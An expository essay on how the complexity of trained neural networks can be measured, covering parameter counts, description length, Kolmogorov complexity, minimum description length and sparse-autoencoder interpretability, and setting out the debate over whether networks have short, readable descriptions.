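# How complex is a trained neural network? Parameter counts and compact descriptions

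## What a trained network consists of and how its size can be measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, also known as weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets their values by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs on a large collection of examples are good enough. It is hard to say how complex the finished network is, because large networks have billions of parameters, yet the code that trains them can fit on a few pages. Possible measures include the number of parameters, the number of bits in the file that holds them, and the length of the shortest description from which someone could rebuild the network, and these can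 differ greatly. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network has any description that is both short and accurate.

### Parameters, architecture and training

The basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation that takes in several numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function g:

y = g(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

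A common choice of g, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, so both count as parameters. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer, called activations, become the inputs of the next. Neurons are named for their loose resemblance to brain cells, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two neurons. A layer of 10 neurons, each of which takes the same 100 inputs, has 10 × 100 = 1,000 weights, or 1,010 parameters if each neuron also has a constant.

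A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, which neurons feed which, and what fixed functions sit between them. The architecture determines the number of parameters but not their values, which come from training. Training usually starts from random values. The training program runs the network on examples from the training data, such as labeled photographs, and an objective (or loss function) scores how far the outputs are from the right answers. A learning rule then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would improve the score, and shifts all of them a small step in the better direction. After many such steps, the parameters stop changing and the network can be used on new inputs.

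A network's recipe is the architecture, objective, learning rule and training code that its designer writes down before the data come in. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, also separate the recipe from the rest of a network's description. They put the recipe for a network that learns to recognise objects at fewer than 100 lines of code, while the trained network has millions of weights.

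### Complete knowledge without understanding

Anyone who has a network's architecture and weights has, in one sense, all the facts about it. They can compute the output for any input, read every intermediate value, change a weight and run the network again. No neuroscientist has ever had such access to a brain. But Lillicrap and Kording admit that neither they nor anyone they know feels they understand how such a network works. If asked how it distinguishes a cat from a dog, they can point to the weights and the elementary operations but can add very little.

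*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, traces the gap to the way people build them. Developers design the training process, which produces capabilities that nobody designed, so a network can work without anyone understanding its mechanism.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in practical terms, as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other goal, such as controlling it more precisely or designing a better one. Running the network also predicts its behaviour, but only for one input at a time, and it gives no grounds for expecting any particular behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. Lillicrap and Kording have a more demanding standard. They suggest that a good intermediate language for describing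 networks would let a programmer write a powerful image recogniser or Go player directly in high-level code, without any training. A person could predict a good deal about a network and still be far from understanding it by that standard.

### From counting parameters to counting bits

The usual measure of a network's size is its parameter count, which is easy to state but crude, because it does not reflect how much each parameter matters or how precisely it must be stored. The size of the stored file is a little better. It equals the parameter count multiplied by the number of bits per parameter, so a network with 1,000 parameters at 32 bits each takes up 32,000 bits.

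Suppose now that half of these 1,000 parameters are zero and that 8 bits are enough for each of the others. The zeros do not need to be stored as numbers, because a mask can record their positions using 1,000 bits, with a 1 for each nonzero parameter and a 0 for each zero. The other 500 values take 500 × 8 = 4,000 bits, which brings the total to 5,000 bits, less than a sixth of the original file. The parameter count does not reflect this saving, because the network still nominally has 1,000 parameters.

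The figure of 5,000 bits assumes that the writer and reader of the description have already agreed that the mask comes first and which 256 values the 8-bit numbers stand for. If those values lie on an evenly spaced grid fixed in advance, specifying them takes almost no bits. If they are 256 arbitrary 32-bit numbers, listing them takes another 8,192 bits, more than the rest of the description. A description length is therefore meaningful only relative to a code. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald makes the general point that every description presupposes a description method, a rule that maps each description to exactly one object. The description length of a network is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code, to a stated accuracy.

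A description's accuracy matters as much as the code it uses. A lossless description lets the reader recover every parameter exactly. The short file in the example is lossless if the 500 values already lay on the 8-bit grid. If they were 32-bit numbers rounded to the nearest grid point, the file is lossy, so the reader recovers a slightly different network and someone has to check whether the difference affects its outputs. A lossy description therefore needs a tolerance, which can be set on the weights, on the outputs for a particular set of inputs, or on the score at some task. An error that is small by one of these measures may be large by another.

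An exact description of the weights can also contain bits that don't affect the network's behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the description but not the function the network computes. A layer of 10 neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orderings, so up to about 22 bits of the description may only record which ordering training happened to produce.

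Two models with the same number of parameters can also differ in complexity. Grünwald compares two formulas from psychophysics that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it feels: y = axᵇ + Z and y = a ln(x + b) + Z, where Z is random noise. Both have two free parameters, a and b, but the first can fit many more patterns of data than the second and is in that sense more complex. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) say in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the relation between parameter count and effective complexity is unclear for neural networks.

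### The shortest possible description

The length of an object's description depends on the code. The object's Kolmogorov complexity is its length under the best possible code, defined as the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for U and |p| is the program's length in bits. Grünwald illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the sequence itself. The third looks irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and a good code can use that imbalance alone to shorten it to roughly 7,200 bits.

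Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of an object's shortest program by at most a constant, because each language can run the other's programs through an interpreter. The constant is the same for every object, so it matters little for long objects but may dominate the total length for short ones.

No algorithm can compute K for every object. One can always find an upper bound, since a compressed file together with its unpacking program is itself a description. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) recalls Gregory Chaitin's theorem that lower bounds can be proved only up to a limit, which depends on the formal system and is often no more than a few thousand in practice. Nearly all long strings have a complexity above that limit, but the system cannot prove this of any particular one. So no one can prove that a trained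 network has no short description in this strict sense. Anyone who believes it has to rely on other evidence, such as the failure of many attempts to find one.

A program that contains the training recipe, the training data and the starting random numbers can print a trained network's final weights, provided the arithmetic runs identically every time. The program's length is therefore an upper bound on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity, however many parameters there are. The program may need months on thousands of processors, but the definition places no limit on running time. Finzi and colleagues regard this as a defect and propose a different quantity, epiplexity, for the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

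### The two-part code

In practice researchers choose a narrower code, one whose lengths they can actually compute, and they describe the network together with the data it is meant to account for. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, recommends the model M that makes the following sum as small as possible for the data D:

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

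L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model. L(D | M) is the number of bits that describe the data to someone who already has the model. If the model assigns probability P to what actually happened, describing that outcome takes −log₂ P bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three, so a network that predicts its data better also compresses it better. Donoway and colleagues stress that this number of bits is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss, a common training objective.

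The network with 1,000 parameters shows how the two terms trade off. Suppose it sorts 10,000 photographs into ten classes, and the receiver has the photographs but not the labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, or about 33,200 bits in all. Suppose also that the network gives every correct label a probability of 1/2, so a receiver who has the network needs only 1 bit per label, or 10,000 bits. With the weights at 32 bits each, the total is 32,000 + 10,000 = 42,000 bits, so by the MDL principle the network is worse than no model. With the 5,000-bit description, assuming it is exact, the total is 15,000 bits, and the network is clearly worth having. The network makes the same predictions in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the code used for L(M).

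Grünwald acknowledges a weakness of the two-part code. The same model can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, so the conclusion may depend on an arbitrary choice. For large networks, the error tends to be an overestimate. Finzi and colleagues warn that storing the weights directly can greatly overstate the information in them, particularly when a large network has trained on relatively little data. One alternative is a prequential code, which avoids sending the weights by sending the data item by item, encoding each item with a model trained on those already sent.

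### Descriptions that people can use

None of these measures reflects how easily a person can understand a description. A compressed file is shorter than the original but harder to understand. In distillation, developers train a small "student" network on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student may reproduce most of the teacher's behaviour with far fewer parameters, but it is still a table of numbers. Lillicrap and Kording argue that such compressed networks are not understandable to humans in any meaningful sense. The recipe is easier to understand, since students learn to read and modify it in an ordinary course, but it does not explain how the finished network reaches a particular answer. Brevity is therefore at best one of several conditions for a description that a person can use.

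People who hope for such a description usually try to break the network into components, meaning parts that can each serve as a unit of explanation. Single neurons work badly as components because many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "is written in French", and it is usually taken to correspond to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the term still lacks a satisfying formal definition. A circuit is a group of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation.

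A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features as arrows at 120 degrees to one another. When only the first feature is active, with value 1, a readout along its own arrow gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −1/2, which a ReLU turns into the correct value of 0. When two features are active at once, each with value 1, their readouts fall to 1/2, an error called interference. The arrangement therefore works as long as features are rarely active together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a given type can still read each of them back to a given tolerance. They also caution that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, don't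 prove superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features' directions don't overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network used to find such directions. It takes a layer's activations, re-expresses them as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and rebuilds the activations from that combination. The result is a lossy description in the sense above. Researchers measure the loss by putting the rebuilt activations back into the original network and seeing how much its performance drops. This is one test of faithfulness, which is how closely a description reproduces what the network computes, including when parts are removed.

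A sparse autoencoder mostly shows what a network represents at one point. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that it does not necessarily show how later layers transform that representation. A transcoder partly fills this gap. It is also sparse, but it learns to produce a layer's output from that layer's input, so it approximates a step of the computation as well as representing a state. Parameter decomposition splits the trained weights, rather than the activations, into components.

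## The view that a trained network has no short description

Researchers who look for features and circuits usually assume that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain what the network does, and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether such explanations are unique, lists both as key assumptions of the field. Lillicrap and Kording doubt them for any network that does something difficult. Their main argument is that if a task requires a lot of knowledge that cannot be compressed, then every system that does it well must contain that knowledge, and so must every complete description of the system.

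### From tic-tac-toe to Go

Lillicrap and Kording start from the premise that a description provides understanding only if it is compact, because people can read and remember only so much. A printout of every weight is too long to qualify, however accurate it is.

A short description is enough to play tic-tac-toe well. The game has 255,168 possible sequences of play, yet according to Lillicrap and Kording, a player who follows three rules cannot lose. The rules, which a child can learn in an afternoon, compress a strategy (a choice of move for every position that can come up) rather than the list of games.

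The rules of Go are also few, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing it well. General advice helps a beginner, but it has exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. Lillicrap and Kording argue that strong play depends on a long tail of rules, a very large number that each matter only in rare positions. A long tail is hard to summarize because a short list leaves out too much. Suppose that strong play takes a million rules, exactly one of which applies in each position, and that the rule at rank r applies with a frequency proportional to 1/r. The 100 most common rules then cover about 36% of positions, and the 10,000 most common cover about 68%. Covering 90% takes around 237,000 rules.

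Lillicrap and Kording think compression is even less likely for systems that deal with the world rather than a board game, as most capable systems do. Knowing what a zebra looks like is little help in recognising an accordion. A system that recognises thousands of kinds of object has to learn what each one looks like, and no general principle generates these facts. Lillicrap and Kording support this with rough numbers. They estimate that recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, takes at least about 100,000 parameters, and they compare the size of the genome with the amount that people know.

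Go and the accordion are hard to compress for different reasons. A program of a few dozen lines could play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation, given unlimited time. Perfect Go therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, and AlphaZero learned to play at a very high level from the rules and games against itself. A player needs the long tail of Go rules only to choose a move in a reasonable time. But a system that had never received any information about accordions could not work out what one looks like, however long it computed. The case that a capable network has no short description of any kind is therefore much stronger for knowledge of the world than for skill at Go.

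### The analogy with a gas

Lillicrap and Kording reject the idea that a few well-chosen quantities could describe a trained network the way temperature and pressure describe a gas. Averages work well for a litre of air, which contains more than 10²² molecules, because the molecules are interchangeable and nobody cares what any one of them is doing. A trained network's weights are not interchangeable, and the differences between them hold what the network has learned.

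A thought experiment supports this view. If the weights within each layer of a trained network were shuffled at random, their mean and spread would stay the same, but the network would almost certainly stop recognising anything. So a description that consists only of such statistics can't be complete, though it can still answer particular questions. Meteorologists, for example, make useful forecasts of rain without tracking individual molecules.

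The weather is a favourite example of two other sceptics, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott. Their article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that trained networks are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections between their parts. Meteorologists, biologists and psychologists begin with the large-scale properties of such systems, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do the same. They favour representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they think a complete and readable account is out of reach, but they are more hopeful about high-level descriptions of the finished network.

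### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in short-term memory takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers might be able to simplify the model greatly and make it orders of magnitude more efficient. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

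Hinton's remark is good evidence against a short list of rules, since programmers tried for decades to write one and failed. It is weaker evidence against other kinds of description, because those programmers didn't have a working system to study, as researchers now do.

A short explanation implies a small model only if the explanation is complete and a computer can run it, in which case the explanation is itself a small model. Most explanations rely on what the reader already knows. The sentence "the network answers yes when the picture shows a person on foot" takes up less than 100 bytes, and for a good network it predicts the answer on most photographs. It is short because the reader knows what a person on foot looks like, whereas a computer would need the weights to recognize one. The sentence also fails to predict the network's mistakes. Even a short description that a computer can run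 may be too slow to use. For example, a Go program that searches every continuation is tiny but would never finish choosing its first move.

A description could also be much longer than a kilobyte and still be far shorter than a terabyte. A 300-page book with 2,000 characters per page holds about 600 kilobytes, so 1,000 such books hold about 600 megabytes, less than a thousandth of a terabyte. No one could keep all of that in mind, but a team could work with it. The comparison with a paragraph rules out the most ambitious kind of explanation, but not one as long as these books.

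Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument from edge cases is harder to answer. They accept that researchers can compress a model greatly by picking out its core features, but they say this loses the long tail of unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's size exists to handle those cases, and accidents also tend to happen in them. In the made-up example above, someone who had learned the 10,000 most common rules would understand the player in two positions out of three and would have no warning about the rest. An explanation can therefore be right about nearly every input that a tester tries and still miss one that leads to an accident.

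Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. In one study, researchers found a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they switched to another dataset. In another, a team at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the parts they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. These results show that particular explanations were incomplete, but either the network has no better explanation or the method failed to find it. Hendrycks and Hiscott also observe that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing whole layers, and they take this as a reason to study overall organisation rather than single parts. The same observation suggests that much of the terabyte is redundant, which would weaken the argument from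 file size.

### Attempts at a proof

Several authors have tried to express this intuition mathematically. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph of steps, each labelled with an operation on data, and argues that one should not expect generic settings of a network's parameters to have succinct algorithmic descriptions. A simple count makes this plausible. There are far fewer short programs than n-bit files, so fewer than one file in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the file itself. But this count has little bearing on trained networks, because training picks out very unusual parameter values, which a program that reruns the training can reproduce however many there are.

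Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. His main theorem is that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This is almost true by definition, because an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be the same function, and the model would then be just as simple. The theorem does not establish how many inputs differ or whether those differences matter.

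In the same paper, Rao also considers arbitrary facts, represented by functions that assign a random yes or no to each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Rao's proof establishes that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers gets at least a quarter of them wrong. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong, because an explanation that copied 60% of the table and answered yes to everything else would get about 80% right. The weaker version is still enough to support Lillicrap and Kording's point about the world. If the facts really are arbitrary, no short rule comes close to reproducing them.

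Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the task as well. They prove that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation, and complete faithfulness, by which they mean that someone could compute the AI's output probabilities from the explanation to any precision. For an input x and an output y, their inequality is

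−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the AI gives to y, e is the explanation of its behaviour on x, |e| is the number of characters in e, and L is the largest number of bits a character takes. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the AI, the input or the output. As in the two-part code, the explanation and about −log Q(y | x) further bits together specify y. They therefore act as a program for y, and their total length cannot be much less than C(y | x).

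How strong the bound is depends on the case. If the right output is 1,000 coin flips, C is about 1,000 bits, but so is −log Q for a perfect model, and the explanation can be as short as "it flips coins". If the output is one of 1,000 labels, specifying it never takes more than about 10 bits, so the inequality barely constrains the explanation of a single answer. The bound becomes a significant constraint when one treats a million photographs as a single input and their labels as a single output. An explanation of the whole network then has to account for all the labels the network predicts well. Its minimum length depends on how far the labels can be compressed given the photographs, which is the point in dispute. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of computing their measure of the environment's complexity in practice. They hypothesize that real environments are complex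 enough, and support this with the history of text generation, where nothing worked well until language models became large.

### Long descriptions made of readable parts

Even if the hypothesis is right, it rules out only a description that is both complete and short. A dictionary is long, and its pairings of words with meanings are hard to compress, since the sound of "accordion" reveals almost nothing about what the word means. People still use dictionaries easily, because they can find the entry they want and understand it without reading the others.

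Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation might still be readable, but only for regular explanations, such as the string 01 repeated a million times. They correctly answer that a regular text has a short equivalent, which their theorem would exclude. This answer does not cover texts that are irregular but still usable, such as a dictionary. They also assume that an excessively long explanation is unreadable whatever it contains, which is true only if someone has to read all of it.

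Whether a network resembles a dictionary depends on how its parts interact. If 1,000 parts work independently, 1,000 entries are enough to describe them. But if every pair interacts in its own way, the description must also cover 499,500 pairs, and no entry can be understood alone. The argument from incompressible knowledge doesn't show which case holds, because the same amount of knowledge could be stored either way. In the opposing programme, researchers build explanations from parts and judge them by their description length. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) is a recent example.

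A single question about a network can also have a short answer even when the whole network has no short description. For example, an experimenter can edit the backgrounds of images to find out whether a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows. The answer is a yes or no, or at most a few numbers. Rao argues that an explanation restricted to one region of inputs can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model, and Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts that matter for the application. But someone has to think of the question first, and edge cases are dangerous largely because nobody thought to ask about them.

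### Describing the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording instead conclude that if the trained network has no compact description but its recipe does, researchers should describe the recipe. They extend this to neuroscience and conjecture that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far easier to understand than the resulting tuning and connections.

Kording had argued along these lines before. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) proposed that the brain optimises cost functions, which differ between brain areas and over development, and contrasted this approach with the study of detailed codes and circuits. A few months after their 2019 essay, Lillicrap and Kording joined a group of more than 30 researchers in making a similar case. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) urged neuroscientists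 to concentrate on architectures, objective functions and learning rules. Kording also co-wrote *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), whose full title calls such networks "a language for expressing computational hypotheses". That fits the earlier proposal, since a researcher can state a hypothesis about the brain as a choice of recipe and test the networks it produces.

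A recipe can explain much of what many networks have in common, but little about a particular network. For example, vision networks often develop detectors for edges at particular angles in their first layer, and a theory of training on natural images could account for this without listing any network's weights. But the same 100 lines of code can produce a network that sorts dogs from cats or one that looks for tumours, depending on the training photographs, so nobody could tell from the code which of the two they had.

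The obvious fix is to add the training data to the description. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay has asked whether vision researchers would then have to include all of ImageNet in their account of how vision works. A network with 25 million parameters at 32 bits each takes up 100 megabytes, while a million photographs of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, so the description would be 1,000 times as long as the network.

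Lindsay suggests looking for sufficient statistics, a small set of numbers that contains everything in the data that affects the result. These exist in simple cases, such as fitting a straight line to a million points by least squares, which requires only the number of points and a few sums. For natural images, researchers have mostly studied simple correlations, which are not enough for recognising objects, and Lindsay hopes that better models of images will supply richer summaries. But if Lillicrap and Kording are right about the world, any adequate summary of the photographs will also be long, and the recipe is short because it leaves out what the network learned from them.

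A recipe can still help people who study the finished network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training works. It describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, and suggests that learning mechanics could make that field's core assumptions precise and explain how and why mechanisms form during training.

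## The view that a network can be understood through its parts

The source code of a large program can run to millions of lines, but programmers can work with it by reading the functions they need and relying on each one to do the same thing wherever the program uses it. Many interpretability researchers hope to read trained networks in the same way. They mostly accept that a complete description will be long, but they think it can be built from parts that people can understand one at a time.

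### Parameters as a program

Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, starts from the number of possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs one by one. But one line of code can check whether more than half of the pixels are black, and anyone who reads it knows how it will classify every image. Olah points out that a network's parameters are also a finite description of what it does on every input, "if we can somehow understand them".

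Olah considers some easier approaches, such as studying toy networks with very few inputs, or a large network's behaviour close to a single input. He once hoped that understanding a network on realistic inputs alone would be enough, but he came to think that these are still far too varied. In almost any photograph, for example, an arbitrary object could enter the frame from any side.

Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs the program, and its activations to the computer's memory. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for, so someone reverse engineering a compiled program has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables and what each variable represents. The equivalent step for a network is to divide its activations into features that people can understand separately.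 Olah thinks this matters more than modularity, the division of a program into self-contained blocks, because a program whose memory has no coherent variables is much harder to read than one written as a single giant function. Once people understand the features, they can also understand each parameter, because it connects two of them.

One weakness of the comparison is that the compiled program once had a readable version, which people wrote with named variables that the compiler discarded. Nobody wrote the network, and it may never have had a readable version. Olah acknowledges that polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle. "Finite" is also a modest claim, since a table of answers for all 10²³⁶ images would be finite too. Olah's argument establishes that understanding a network doesn't require going through every input, but not how much reading remains. He warns against expecting a short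 explanation and expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

### Short and accurate descriptions

*Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), a research agenda posted on the AI Alignment Forum, made short descriptions an explicit goal. A list of a network's weights is too long, and people can't tell from it what the weights mean. Sharkey therefore wants a mathematical description, which splits the network into unlabelled parts, and a semantic description, which explains in words what each part does. Each should be as short and as accurate as possible, though shorter descriptions are usually less accurate.

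Curve detectors, a group of neurons found in an image-recognition network, illustrate the trade-off between brevity and accuracy. At first they seemed simply to respond to curves at a particular angle. Researchers then examined the weights that feed these neurons and found that curves in the opposite orientation suppress them, which made the description longer but more accurate.

The length of a description also depends on the choice of parts. A ReLU is either on or off for a given input, and across a region of inputs that share the same on-off pattern, the whole network is a simple linear formula. One could describe the network by listing the formula for each region, but 1,000 ReLUs have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Sharkey rejects these regions as units of explanation because there are far too many of them.

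Sharkey planned to train a sparse autoencoder on every layer and then link the features of neighbouring layers with transcoders. This would produce a "decompiled" network that computes directly with features. Researchers would group the features into circuits, and an automated procedure would describe each feature by what activates it and what it affects. Sharkey admitted that nobody had a formal reason to expect sparse features to have short descriptions in words. The case for them rested on the fact that they seemed to work and on a vague assumption that the data contain sparse features. He has since also worked on parameter decomposition.

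More generally, we can expect useful parts because a network that handles new inputs well probably reuses the same computations on many inputs. Sharkey and colleagues hypothesize that this reuse produces generalisation. We need to describe such a computation only once, even if the network uses it a million times.

### When parts save description

Suppose a network has 1,000 components and each takes 100 bits to describe, for a total of 100,000 bits. If each input uses 20 components, there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ possible combinations. Nobody could describe these one by one, but if every component does the same thing in every combination, the 100,000 bits are enough to describe them all.

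If each of the 499,500 pairs of components interacts in its own way, and each interaction takes 10 bits to describe, then describing the interactions takes about 5 million bits, 50 times as many as describing the components. If triples also interact in their own ways, there are another 166 million interactions to describe.

The description is much shorter if only 1% of the pairs interact. Naming a pair takes about 19 bits and describing its interaction takes 10, so 4,995 interactions take about 145,000 bits. A general rule can shorten the description further. Suppose the components fall into 10 types, and the interaction between two components depends only on their types. Labelling every component with its type takes about 3,300 bits, and a table of the 55 possible pairings of types takes 550. Breaking a network into parts therefore shortens its description only if the interactions are few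 or follow general rules.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn a strict version of this condition into a requirement, which they call independent additivity. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the active features and e(z) is the explanation of z, they require that

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

On this view, someone who understands each feature separately also understands them together, just as someone who knows each word in "big blue bouncy ball" understands the phrase. Proponents argue that people can't keep track of arbitrary interactions between features, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

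An ordinary sparse autoencoder meets the requirement when it rebuilds a layer's activations, because it adds up one vector per active feature. But the next layer may not treat the features additively. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 if features a and b are both present with value 1, and 0 if only one is. Separate accounts of a and b would miss this joint effect. A commenter on *Sparsify* argued that where later computation is not additive, the penalty for active features should grow combinatorially with their number.

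### Total length and length per input

The total description length of the example network covers all its components and interactions. Its description length per input is much smaller. Specifying which 20 of the 1,000 components are active takes 138 bits. If the strength of each active component takes another 7 bits, the total per input is 278 bits.

The description needed for each input stays short even if every pair of components interacts in its own way. Twenty components form 190 pairs, so a researcher studying one input needs to look up only 1,900 bits of interactions. Each input can therefore look simple even though the total description is 5 million bits long. The researcher would need at least 2,629 inputs to see every pair once, and far more if the inputs often repeated the same pairs.

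Giving every input its own component would make the length per input even smaller. With a million inputs, naming the right component would take only 20 bits. But each component would have to describe what 20 shared components did before, which would take at least 2,000 bits, or 2 billion bits for all the components. The shared components, all their pairwise interactions and a million inputs at 278 bits each take about 283 million bits in total.

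Ayonrinde and colleagues make the same comparison for a real network, the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Their sparse autoencoder uses 25,000 features to describe one layer, with about 65 active on each token (a word or piece of a word). Identifying each active feature takes 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so describing the layer's activations takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. They admit that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

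At the other extreme, they imagine a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits per token, although their own formula gives about 2,006. Both figures are higher than 1,405, so the sparsest description is not the shortest. They also compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits equally well. The features with the shortest description looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Sparser autoencoders had features that looked like whole digits, while denser ones had small fragments.

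These figures leave out the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues treat as a fixed addition to the description's length that matters less as the data grow. But it adds a great deal to the total. A dictionary of 25,000 features with 768 numbers each contains 19.2 million numbers, while one layer of this GPT-2 has about 7 million parameters. At the same precision, the dictionary would take up more space than the layer.

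### The network alone or the network with its data

In a comment on *Sparsify*, a reader named Erik wrote that it was not obvious to him that sparse autoencoders shorten the network's description in any meaningful sense, because they make features sparser but use more of them and lose accuracy. He added that if a large loss of accuracy is acceptable, one could also get a shorter description by training a smaller model.

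Sharkey replied that researchers should describe the network together with its dataset. Superposition allows a network to do different computations on different inputs, depending on which features are active, so he thought nobody could understand the network without the dataset. A description of both can be longer than the network and still compress what the network does across the dataset. A smaller network that performed equally well would presumably do the same computations, packed more tightly, so this kind of description would be no shorter.

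Another commenter objected that adding the dataset should only increase the size by a constant factor, perhaps 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Sharkey answered that the two sizes multiply, since a full account would include how each piece of data interacts with each weight. With a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that record would have about 2 × 10¹⁹ entries. But anyone who has the network and the data can regenerate the record by running the network, so the record's shortest description is hardly longer than the network and data combined. It is therefore easy to write a description shorter than the raw record, and having one doesn't show that the components describe the network more briefly than its weights do.

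Sharkey eventually accepted Erik's summary that a sparse autoencoder gives a longer description of the network alone than a list of neurons does, and that the claim of brevity applies to the network together with its dataset. Erik still thought this claim depended heavily on what counts as a part, when a part is active and how one compresses the list of active parts. Sharkey admitted that he had no formal definition. Another commenter suggested measuring the length of a formal proof about the network's behaviour, an idea behind later work on compact proofs.

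### A manual as long as 100,000 novels

Ryan, another commenter on *Sparsify*, doubted that a full explanation could be much smaller than the network. A 10-terabyte model might need a manual of about 10 terabytes, roughly 10 million times the length of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten the manual by a factor of 100, because readers already know what many words mean, but it would still be about 100,000 times the length of the novel.

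Sharkey thought this estimate reasonable, but replied that AI systems could do most of the work and that many uses don't need the whole manual. He suggested that an audit for deception might involve explaining only 0.0001% of the network. On Ryan's figures, that share of the manual would be 10 megabytes, or about 10 novels, which a small team could read. But the auditors would first have to find the right 10 megabytes, and they would need some reason to believe that nothing in the rest of the network produces deception in another way. Sharkey conceded that training a network against its own explanations might require understanding almost all of it.

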